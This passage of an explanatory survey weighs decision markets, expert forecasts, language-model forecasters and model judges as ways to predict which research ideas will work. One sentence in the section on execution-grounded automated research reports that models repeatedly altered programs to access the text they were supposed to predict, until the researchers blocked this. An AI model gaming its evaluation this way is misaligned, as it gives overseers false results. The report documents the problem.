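All these forecasts concerned replications that someone had already decided to run. Dreber and colleagues suggested using market prices to choose which studies to replicate, an arrangement economists call a decision market. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, letting 162 social scientists trade on 41 online experiments from one journal. The traders knew in advance that the 12 studies with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest would be replicated, along with two picked at random from the other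 17.

Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, as did four of the 12 with the lowest. Across all 26 studies, prices correlated with outcomes at 0.51. The correlation would probably have been lower across all 41, because the rule selected mostly studies with very high or very low prices, and leaving out the middle of a range tends to raise a correlation.

The two random picks gave traders a reason to bet according to their beliefs on every study. Without them, nobody could have earned anything by trading on a study likely to end up in the middle, and people would have put their tokens only on studies they expected to be chosen for replication. Because any given study was unlikely to be picked at random, Holzmeister and colleagues scaled up the payoffs on the randomly chosen ones. A research funder could similarly fund a few randomly chosen proposals that its panel had rejected,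 which would show how often the panel's rejections were mistakes.

A decision market also needs a goal, which someone other than the traders must set. Dreber and colleagues mention replicating the studies least likely to replicate. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest choosing the studies that researchers are least sure about or disagree about most. If the aim is to learn as much as possible from each replication, the second rule is better, because a study priced at 5% will almost certainly fail to replicate, and researchers would learn little from a failure they already expected.

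### Truth and worth

Replicability is a good criterion for scoring judgments because anyone can check it and the result doesn't depend on taste. But a finding can be true without being worth pursuing. Suppose one hypothesis has a 90% chance of being right and would be worth 1 if it were, while another has a 10% chance and would be worth 100. The second is worth about 11 times as much in expectation, yet a judge who ranked hypotheses perfectly by their chance of being right would rank it below the first.

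Judging by the psychology markets, this conflict is common. Dreber and colleagues used the market prices and the studies' statistical power to estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be true before anyone tested it. The median probability was 9%. It rose to 56% after the original study, then to 98% after a successful replication or fell to 6% after a failed one. They suggest that the low starting point may reflect journals' preference for surprising results. Someone who chose hypotheses by how likely they were to be true would have avoided most of these, including the surprising ones that turned out to be right.

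In a blog post, *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Gelman (2015) objects to calling such hypotheses true or false, and thinks the probability that one is true generally has no real meaning. This is a good objection to the 9% figure, since most psychological effects vary in size from one setting to another. It is a weaker objection to the markets themselves, because a contract pays according to the result of a specified test.

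That dependence on a specified test is also the main limit on what markets can be used to judge. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (2009) notes that they work best when someone can settle the question objectively at a set time. Whether an HIV vaccine will be approved by a given year is such a question, but scientists usually accept a hypothesis gradually, without one deciding event. Traders in replication markets waited months for their money, and few people would tie up money for the decades it can take to judge a new research direction.

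Traders could bet directly on the worth of research if someone agreed to judge it. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) applied markets to the Research Excellence Framework, in which panels grade the research of British universities. Traders in these markets predict the panels' grades, so even perfect predictions would repeat the panels' mistakes. Bets on citations would have a similar problem, because citations depend partly on fashion and visibility.

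*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* describes the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for a different way to use markets to steer research. A funder would subsidise a market on a question it cares about instead of paying a chosen team to answer it. Under the logarithmic rule, the funder does this by raising b. If b is $1 million and the price is at 50%, a researcher who finds out the answer before anyone else can earn up to about $690,000 by trading on it. The funder would still have to judge which questions deserve the money, but not which team is best.

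## Predicting the results of experiments before they are run

Replication forecasts concern experiments that someone has already run, but a researcher deciding what to do next needs forecasts of experiments that nobody has run. The researcher can then skip experiments whose results are easy to foresee and drop ideas that will clearly fail.

Even a mediocre forecaster can save a lot of work. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, 10 of which would work, and a forecaster who correctly judges 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. The forecaster approves 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones, so the team needs about three experiments per success instead of ten. With a forecaster who correctly judges 60% of each, it needs seven. However, the forecaster also rejects some good ideas, which may well be the most surprising ones.

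A team that wants to understand something, rather than raise a score, should favour experiments whose results it can't predict, as with replications. The results should also be ones that would change what the team does next.

### Experts, students and lay people

DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested how well people predict the results of an experiment on motivation. Online participants pressed the A and B keys as quickly as they could under 15 different treatments, some of which offered money. A group of 208 economists and psychologists forecast how hard the participants would work under each treatment, as did PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and people recruited online.

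The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the experts also forecast more accurately than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which is mostly what a researcher choosing among treatments needs. Someone who knows roughly how fast people press keys can get close to every result without knowing which incentive works best. More cited or more senior experts were no more accurate than the others. Pope (2017), in *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better*, adds that by several measures the professors did no better than students or other non-experts.

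This was one experiment on one simple task, but its result fits Bowen's analysis of five other studies, in which behavioural scientists did no better than simple rules.

### Models outside AI research

Early tests of language models gave more encouraging results. Luo and colleagues took abstracts of neuroscience papers and had a language model rewrite the findings, leaving the background and methods unchanged. Models were better than human experts at picking the original abstract. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, consider the task easy because even a small fine-tuned model (one given extra training on examples) scored above 80%. The judge also sees two complete abstracts and only has to notice which one is consistent, whereas a researcher planning an experiment has no finished abstract to read.

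Hewitt and colleagues had models predict the results of social science experiments, in work first released in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2026. The models had real predictive ability but overestimated effect sizes.

Newer models still struggle with broader questions. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions across eight disciplines. Given an advance and four possible methods, GPT-5.4 picked the method that researchers had used 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But its predictions of whether an advance would happen at all were right only 49% of the time, and the five other models were also close to 50%.

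The second result is hard to interpret. Some questions described real advances and others described altered versions that didn't happen, and the difference could be a fine detail, such as whether a compound prolonged a painkiller's effect. GPT-5.4 scored only 50% even on advances from before its training data ended. Either it had not absorbed those papers, or the questions depend on details that can't be worked out even with good knowledge of the field. In the latter case, the low scores are weak evidence about whether a model could choose a promising project.

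### Which of two ideas will work better

Wen and colleagues built the first benchmark for predicting which of two AI research ideas will score higher. They collected papers from leading conferences and had a language model extract pairs of ideas that each paper compared, and their results. One pair, for example, is two methods for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, tested on three benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper's experiments, because different papers may use different data or settings. They counted the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

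The language model also summarized each idea without its results. For a baseline, an older method that the paper used for comparison, it used the paper that introduced the method, because authors often describe rival methods briefly or unfairly. Students then checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers. At least one idea in each pair came out after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

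Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a search tool that found papers from before the cutoff. They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), five for each of five topics, to judge 45 of the test pairs. The experts averaged nine minutes per judgment.

| Judge | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned system | All 1,585 | 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning | All 1,585 | 51.9% |
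| Fine-tuned system | 45 NLP pairs | 64.4% |
| Majority of five experts | 45 NLP pairs | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 NLP pairs | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 33 unpublished pairs | 63.6% |

Wen and colleagues understate how well models do without fine-tuning when they say that these models do no better than random guessing. They used the same both-orders rule as Tong and colleagues, under which guessing scores 25%. If GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in both orders for, say, three-quarters of the pairs, its score of 51.9% would mean that it was right on 69% of those pairs.

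The system's 15-point lead over the experts is uncertain because it comes from only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right and the experts 22, and two equally good judges whose correct answers were unrelated would differ by seven or more about one time in six. On the other hand, the experts saw each pair in only one order, so they were scored by an easier rule than the system. The 60% for the best experts is inflated because Wen and colleagues picked them by their scores on the same pairs.

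The evidence that the experts predicted poorly is more convincing. Each expert agreed with the majority on their topic 75% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with the agreement between conference reviewers, but five people flipping coins would each agree with their own majority 69% of the time. So the experts had very little shared opinion about which ideas would work. Averaging removes noise, but the experts' judgments contained little besides noise, so taking a majority didn't help them as averaging helped DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters.

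The unpublished pairs came from a study in which researchers carried out 35 new ideas, about half of them from a language model, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Nobody had posted these ideas online, which rules out contamination. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline and was right on 21 of 33. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. How good this score is also depends on how often the new ideas won. If two-thirds of them had lost, always predicting a win for the baseline would have scored 67%.

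### What published pairs leave out

Researchers rarely publish a method that lost to all its baselines. Such failures are therefore mostly missing from collections of published pairs, although they are the ideas a forecaster most needs to recognise.

Training on published results can make a forecaster badly overconfident. Suppose new ideas beat their baselines in nine out of ten published comparisons, but in only one out of ten of the experiments a laboratory tries. A forecaster that learned from the published comparisons starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a new idea, when the right odds are 1 to 9. If an idea's description contains evidence that should raise its chances to 50%, the forecaster will put them at about 99%. The system's drop from 77% on published pairs to 64% on unpublished ones is in the direction this bias would produce, though 33 pairs are too few to be sure.

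A forecaster can also exploit surface cues. If a paper's own method usually wins, for example, the forecaster can simply pick the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead the system to favour them either. They also had a language model propose hundreds of other possible cues, such as more specialised methods, and tested the 289 that were neither too common nor too rare among the winners. On average, the system scored 81% when a cue pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't. It therefore relies to some extent on such cues, or on something correlated with them, but they can't account for most of its success.

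Recency is a bigger problem in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026). Its 11,488 pairs come from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. Scores tend to rise over the years, so the newer method is often the better one. A small fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.1% under the both-orders rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But nearly all the trained models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One began to give "more recent" as a reason for its choices, although the descriptions contained no dates.

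The small model also lost its lead outside NLP, scoring 45.7% on 705 pairs from other fields, while GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Lower scores were likely because Mule and colleagues had not screened out close results from these pairs, but the loss of the lead suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to NLP leaderboards. Some of what it learned did transfer to another dataset, since another version of the model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs without any training on their data.

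In *Proof of Time* (2026), Ye and colleagues widen the test to four kinds of forecast: citations, peer-review awards, the directions of academics' research, and the best benchmark scores over time. Only the last concerns experimental results. Waiting for the outcomes still leaves out unpublished work.

### Ideas that someone ran whatever the result

The remedy for publication bias is to run every idea and keep the failures. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, did this with 288 ideas for eight old competitions on the machine learning site Kaggle. Three language models proposed changes to a working program and carried them out. For half of the ideas, the instructions asked for a change that would look reasonable but make the score worse. Five models then read the program, its score and the proposed change, and predicted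 the new score. (*TasteVal* has a score-prediction test of its own.)

Bansal and colleagues measured changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task. The table covers the 269 ideas with usable results. R² is the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, and its square root is the validity. The last column is calculated from their figures.

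| Model | R² | Validity | Right direction | Actual change per 1σ of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.62σ |

According to the formula for the gain from selection, a team choosing the best of ten such ideas would gain about 1.08σ over a random choice if it used Opus 5.5, and 0.55σ if it used Kimi K3.

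For someone choosing an experiment, who sees the prediction before the result, all five models exaggerated the size of changes. When Opus 5.5 predicted an extra 1σ of improvement, the score improved by only about 0.8σ more. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that every model underestimates the size of changes, because Opus 5.5 predicted only about 1.2σ when the real change was 2σ. But any forecaster with incomplete knowledge should make predictions that are less extreme than the outcomes. With an R² of 0.49, perfectly calibrated predictions would average 0.98σ for a real change of 2σ.

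Validity may be lower than 0.70 in everyday research. The deliberately bad ideas widen the spread of outcomes, whereas a researcher's own list contains only ideas that are meant to help. Models may also have read discussions of these competitions. However, Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the outcomes are partly luck, which would lower the measured validity. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra's R² at 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

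In a typical wrong prediction, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on complexity in a program that recognises dog breeds, and predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a drop, of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

### Records and pilot runs

Bansal and colleagues' models had no record of earlier experiments on the task. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records from nine AI research environments to measure how much such experience improves predictions. The experience raised the rank correlation between predictions and results for untried changes in the same environment by 0.27, and could help more than switching to another model. A test that gives a model no history may therefore underestimate how well the model would choose what to try after a few weeks on a project.

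Running a short trial first helps even more. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had models predict which of two candidate programs would produce the better result. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 65% and 67% from reading alone. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 79% when it could first spend five minutes running simplified versions, and to 84% when it had four hours. The programs came from earlier searches that had put more work into the early leaders, which makes the eventual winner somewhat easier to predict.

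Foster and colleagues then tested whether better predictions produce better research. Their agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 machine learning tasks. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs, and a model chose one to run. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, choosing at random scored 0.684, choosing by reading the programs scored 0.711, and choosing after five-minute trials scored 0.729. Running all 15 and keeping the best, without counting the extra time, scored 0.748. Reading achieved about 40% of the possible gain over random choice, and trials about 70%. Both methods took roughly 15 hours to match the score that random choice reached in 24. Their advantage over random choice was only just statistically significant.

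*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger speed-up. Its models picked the better of two solutions to data problems only 61.5% of the time, but an agent that predicted first and then checked by running converged six times faster. This suggests that even weak predictions can save time when predicting a result is much quicker than running the experiment.

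Researchers also decide when to stop an experiment that is under way. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the runs' settings and code. On smooth curves, the best models' predictions were barely better than those of a program that only extends the curve. On noisy curves, where knowing what the experiment was about helped, their predictions were much better than the program's. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed by a code change that took effect only after the part the models saw. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail, and those are the runs a researcher would most like to stop.

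### Whether the predicted gain matters

In all these tests, the judge is given the benchmark that counts and predicts who will do better on it, which is tactical judgment. Someone could make these predictions perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a higher score would be worth anything.

In one of Bansal and colleagues' competitions, the task is to write a program that predicts which online requests for a free pizza will succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column to the program's data with the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would improve the result by 2.96σ, and the actual improvement was 2.75σ. But a request has a giver only if it succeeded, so the column reveals the outcome. Opus 5.5 had accurately forecast an improvement that is useless to anyone who wants to know a request's chances in advance.

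Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, separate forecasting from choosing a direction. They give a model a project's goal and results so far, and ask which of two directions the project should take next. The project's authors recommended one, and the other comes from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra report how often models choose the authors' direction, but they don't call this accuracy, because the other direction might be better.

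## Research ideas rated first and carried out afterwards

Reviewing research proposals takes more judgment than forecasting which idea will score higher on a benchmark, because the reviewer also has to decide whether an idea is new and worth the effort. Reviewers also seldom learn how the ideas they rejected would have turned out. Two studies at Stanford University avoided this problem. In the first, experts rated written proposals. In the second, other researchers carried out a sample of those proposals, regardless of their ratings, and a new group of experts rated the results.

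### The ratings on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked whether experts would prefer a language model's ideas to researchers' ideas. They recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to each write one proposal for a new prompting method, a way to get better answers from a language model by changing its instructions. The researchers spent 5.5 hours on average and received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the top five ideas.

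For every human proposal, a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Si also chose 49 ideas by hand from the same pool, and only 17 of these were among the system's own picks. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. Finally, 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with two to four for each idea. These were the average scores out of 10:

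| | Human ideas | AI ideas, chosen by the system | AI ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant in all three of Si and colleagues' analyses. But the comparison was uneven. Most of the human writers thought of their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas, so it was fairly ordinary by their own standards. Each AI idea was picked from about 200. The AI ideas were also about 30% longer, and Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that people give higher ratings to ideas expressed in more words.

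The reviewers agreed very little. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, took the ideas that one half had rated in the top and bottom quarters, and compared them with the other half's ratings. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By similar calculations, agreement was 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 papers on language models, where reviewers could see results.

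The best of five model judges matched the reviewers' ratings 53.3% of the time, and the worst 43.3%. Si and colleagues reasonably conclude that models couldn't yet evaluate ideas reliably. But the top and bottom quarters contained only about 65 ideas, so random guessing would typically score about six points above or below 50%. These data therefore can't distinguish the best judge from guessing or from the human reviewers. The same judge had picked the accepted paper over the rejected one 71.4% of the time when ICLR submissions were rewritten as proposals, so success on finished papers may be a poor guide to how well a judge evaluates ideas that nobody has tried.

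### After a hundred hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. They assigned the ideas at random within each person's preferred topics, without revealing the source, and 19 came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers had three months, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. (Wen and colleagues tested their forecaster of benchmark results on ideas from this project.) A group of 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished work. The table shows average scores for the same ideas before and after execution:

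| | Human ideas: before / after | AI ideas: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 / 4.90 | 5.78 / 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 / 4.48 | 5.65 / 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 / 4.78 | 6.00 / 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 / 3.97 | 5.38 / 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up lower on all four, but none of those final differences was significant when each idea counted once. Neither group did well. On the effectiveness scale, a 3 meant a method was mostly no better than existing ones, and a 5 meant mixed results.

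Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work, while nearly all reviewers of the finished projects considered how well it had worked. For example, an AI-generated idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did not do markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual metrics and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

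In six of the AI proposals but none of the human ones, researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of the six had excited reviewers because native speakers of several languages would judge the results. But these replacements explain little of the overall drop, since leaving out all six proposals hardly changed it.

### What the ratings were worth

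Ratings given before execution are useful for choosing among ideas only if the ideas rated higher tend to do better once carried out. Overall scores before and after execution correlated at −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ideas. The pooled correlation was about 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.33.

Noise alone would have kept this correlation low. If ratings follow a bell curve, 56.1% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between the two halves of an idea's reviewers, which gives their combined average a reliability of about 0.21. If a single review of a finished project has a reliability of 0.3, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.63. The scores before and after would then correlate at only about 0.37, even if reviewers' opinions of the ideas and the results would correlate perfectly without noise. The measured correlation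 is probably below that ceiling, but with only 43 projects it is hard to tell whether the ratings are useless or just very noisy.

The evidence of a shared bias is stronger, because averaging over whole groups removes much of the noise. A funder who relied on the ratings would have preferred the AI ideas and apparently gained nothing. The AI system may have made the bias worse by choosing ideas that looked good on paper to another judge.

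The drop in effectiveness is probably exaggerated, however. The executed AI ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas, while the executed human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human ideas. With ratings this noisy, much of these gaps was probably luck and wouldn't recur with new reviewers. Measured from the averages for all ideas, the AI ideas' effectiveness score fell about 1.1 points more than the human ideas' did, rather than 1.83 points more. The difference for novelty stays at about one point.

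Each idea's result also depends on who carried it out. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair on average, but only one person worked on each idea, so a bad result could be due to the idea or the person. The people with AI ideas said they knew their topics slightly better, yet they spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the others. They may have lost interest in weak ideas, or the ideas may have needed less work. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and for how closely they followed the original idea.

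The final measure was again reviewers' opinion. Reviewers could base the effectiveness score on experimental results, but the novelty score is harder to interpret, because disappointing results don't make an idea less new. The new reviewers may have known of more related work, or they may have given failed projects lower scores on everything. Changes in novelty scores had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in overall scores, which fits the second explanation. Counting how many researchers later use the methods would be a more independent check.

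Both studies used a model from June 2024, so they don't show whether ideas from current models would fall as far.

### Ratings of product ideas

Ratings of raw ideas have predicted success better in business. *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2014) compared ratings of the original idea descriptions with sales of the finished products at Quirky, a company that developed household products from ideas proposed by its online community. Ideas rated one standard deviation higher sold at a rate about 50% higher. Consumer panels identified good ideas better than experts did, and as few as 20 consumers gave reliable predictions.

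One likely reason is that consumers who rate a kitchen gadget are a sample of the people who will decide whether it sells, whereas a reviewer's enthusiasm has no effect on whether a prompting method works. Even for household products, ratings of the raw idea predicted people's stated intent to buy the finished design better than that intent predicted sales. Opinions may predict other opinions better than they predict what happens. Kornish and Ulrich also had sales data only for ideas that became products, so they can't show how the rejected ones would have sold.

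By the arithmetic above, having 20 reviewers rate each research idea would raise the reliability of their average score from 0.21 to about 0.7. At the $25 per review that Si and colleagues paid in 2024, this would cost $500 per idea, compared with the roughly $2,700 that each researcher earned for carrying out an idea. Adding reviewers is therefore a cheap way to reduce noise, but it would not remove any bias the reviewers share.

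### Model judges of novelty and soundness

Language models can rate ideas more cheaply still. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested them on research questions, which are easier to judge than whole proposals because they don't commit to a method. They reconstructed the questions behind 746 well-cited computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work that each paper had built on and wrote five questions of their own. For 50 cases, two experts and two model judges compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one and chose the less obvious:

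| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's | Preferred the authors' | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The scoring rule favours GPT-5.5, because a model judge's verdict counts as a win for GPT-5.5 if any of the model's five questions scores above the authors' one. A judge who ranked all six questions at random would therefore report a win for GPT-5.5 83% of the time, almost exactly Gemini's figure. The experts' preference for the authors' questions is better evidence that the model judges were missing something. But the experts agreed with each other on only 60% of the cases, and they would have agreed on about 49% by chance, given how often each preferred the authors' questions.

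The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow, often small changes to a paper it had read. Sinhahajari and colleagues then had Gemini rate, from 0 to 3, how closely each question was tied to a single source. The authors' questions averaged 0.47, and the models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.55, even though each model was scored on the best of its five questions. Gemini could detect narrowness when prompted to rate it, but had not counted it against a question when judging novelty.

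Models also approve flawed plans. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound using the conference reviewers' soundness scores. On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones.

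Telling the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong lowered these figures to 36.2% and 19.9%. The models rejected more but were no better at telling good plans from bad, with balanced accuracy of 58.9% under the ordinary instructions and 58.2% under the strict ones. GPT-5.4 had been one of the more balanced judges, but under the strict instructions it rejected every proposal.

The conference reviewers had seen the results, which might make this an unfair test, so Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The reported rates imply that these experts had a balanced accuracy of about 75% against the conference reviewers' verdicts. On the same proposals, the best model with ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 69%, and the average model 59%. The experts made the opposite mistake from the models, rejecting about 42% of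 the proposals that the conference reviewers had considered sound.

Models detect glaring errors. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Models have trouble with finer distinctions. Baig and colleagues, for example, found that models were less accurate than experts at comparing AI safety proposals. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models on 1,381 ideas written by experts and found that the models avoided very high and very low scores for novelty, which makes them poorly suited to finding the rare exceptional idea.

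*IdeaScientist* (2026) is more favourable to model judges. Two experts scored 50 AI-written proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which the paper treats as comparable to the agreement between the experts. An average is less noisy than one person's scores, so a third expert as good as the first two should reach about 0.63, and the models came close to that. However, the models were predicting experts' opinions of ideas that had not been carried out, and those opinions may have little to do with how the ideas turn out.

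### Running the ideas instead

Some AI research can now be automated cheaply enough that a team can test every idea instead of rating it. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model proposes ideas, turns each into code and runs the experiment. They used it to look for ways to train a small language model to a set standard in less time, and to improve the reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches another model mathematics. The model proposed ideas in rounds of 50 or 80. After the first round, it was given the earlier results and proposed both combinations of ideas that had worked and ideas unlike any before.

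Within ten rounds, the best idea raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment scored 68.8%. Training time fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. The average idea that ran successfully on the mathematics task scored about 44% to 48%, depending on the model and the type of idea, which was typically no better than the original program. The gains came from testing hundreds of ideas and building on the few that worked. In a comparison on the training-time task, this did better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback.

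Even when execution is automatic, an idea's result depends partly on which model codes it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own ideas for the mathematics task, 84% ran successfully, compared with 42% when GPT-5 coded them. A good idea can therefore fail because it is hard to program. An apparent success can also be false. During development, models several times changed the program to give it access to the text it was supposed to predict, and Si and colleagues had to block this. They also didn't test whether the best ideas still work on larger models or other data.

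They then used the experimental results as a reward to train a smaller model to propose better ideas. On the mathematics task, the average score of its ideas, counting failed runs as zero, rose from 25% to 34%. The best idea in each round didn't improve. On the training-time problem, two simple changes that reliably ran made up 51 of the model's 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 at the end. The reward had taught the model to avoid failure, which raises the average score but is poor training for finding one outstanding idea.

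## Comparing AI proposals with the paths researchers took

Si and colleagues needed about a hundred hours of work to learn how one idea turned out. It takes less work to wait and see which ideas researchers take up on their own. Several tests from 2026 give a model only what researchers knew at an earlier point, prompt it for what should come next, and compare its answer with what the researchers did or said they would do. Most of these tests require the model to propose the next step itself, whereas citation-trained judges rank existing papers.

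The tests assume that the researchers took a good path. But fashion, funding and equipment also shape what a field works on, and untried directions leave no papers from which to judge their value. Beyond a certain point, better judgment therefore lowers the score. For example, if a field pursues five directions and three of them are among the five best available, a judge who picks the best five will match the field on three, while one who copies the field's habits will match it on all five.

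### Scoring a batch of proposals against a field

*IdeaTaste* covers four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. For each area, the team built a library of papers published up to the end of 2025 and collected between 1,136 and 5,188 papers from January to August 2026. Six language models searched the library and wrote proposals in batches of 300. For some batches, the models received only a definition of the area, while for others they also received assigned topics, a map of crowded directions, or access to earlier proposals. Including larger batches for later checks, the models wrote more than 90,000 proposals.

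The citation score measures whether the models draw on the same literature as the researchers. The similarity of two documents is the number of sources that both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. For example, suppose one 2026 paper cites sources A, B, C and D, and another cites E, F, G and H. A proposal that cites A, B, C and X has a similarity of 3/5 to the first paper, and a proposal that cites A, B, Y and Z has a similarity of 2/6. Both proposals have a similarity of 0 to the second paper because they share no sources with it.

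- **From the proposals' side:** the first proposal shares three of five sources with the first paper, a similarity of 0.6. The second shares two of six, or 0.33. The average is 0.47.
- **From the papers' side:** the first paper's closest proposal has a similarity of 0.6, but the second paper shares nothing with either proposal. The average is 0.3.
- **The score** is the harmonic mean of the two averages, 2 × 0.47 × 0.3 / (0.47 + 0.3), or about 0.37.

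A batch therefore scores well only if its proposals resemble real papers and don't all resemble the same few.

For the idea score, a language model summarises each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model compares each 2026 paper with the five closest proposals and identifies which parts match. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rarer matches count for more. In automated research, 38% of human papers match another on motivation and 3% on research plan, which gives weights of 1.4 and 5.1. A proposal with the same type, problem and motivation as a paper, but a different approach and plan, gets about 29% of the available credit. If three in ten papers had such a proposal and the rest had no matches, the batch would score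 about 8.6%.

That would be a good score, because researchers rarely match each other closely either. The team found the "human level" by scoring the 2026 papers against one another, which gave 18.5% for citations and 10.5% for ideas in automated research. Averaged over all areas and models, the AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no batch reached half the human level on either measure.

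The human papers had several advantages. Researchers could read work published during 2026, and one group may publish several related papers in a year. Each paper also had more than a thousand others to match, while a batch contained only 300 proposals. But the difference in size explains little of the gap. The 380 automated research papers from January to March scored 15.9% and 12.0% against one another, close to the levels for the full set. When the team enlarged some of two models' batches to the size of the human set, the scores levelled off well below the human level.

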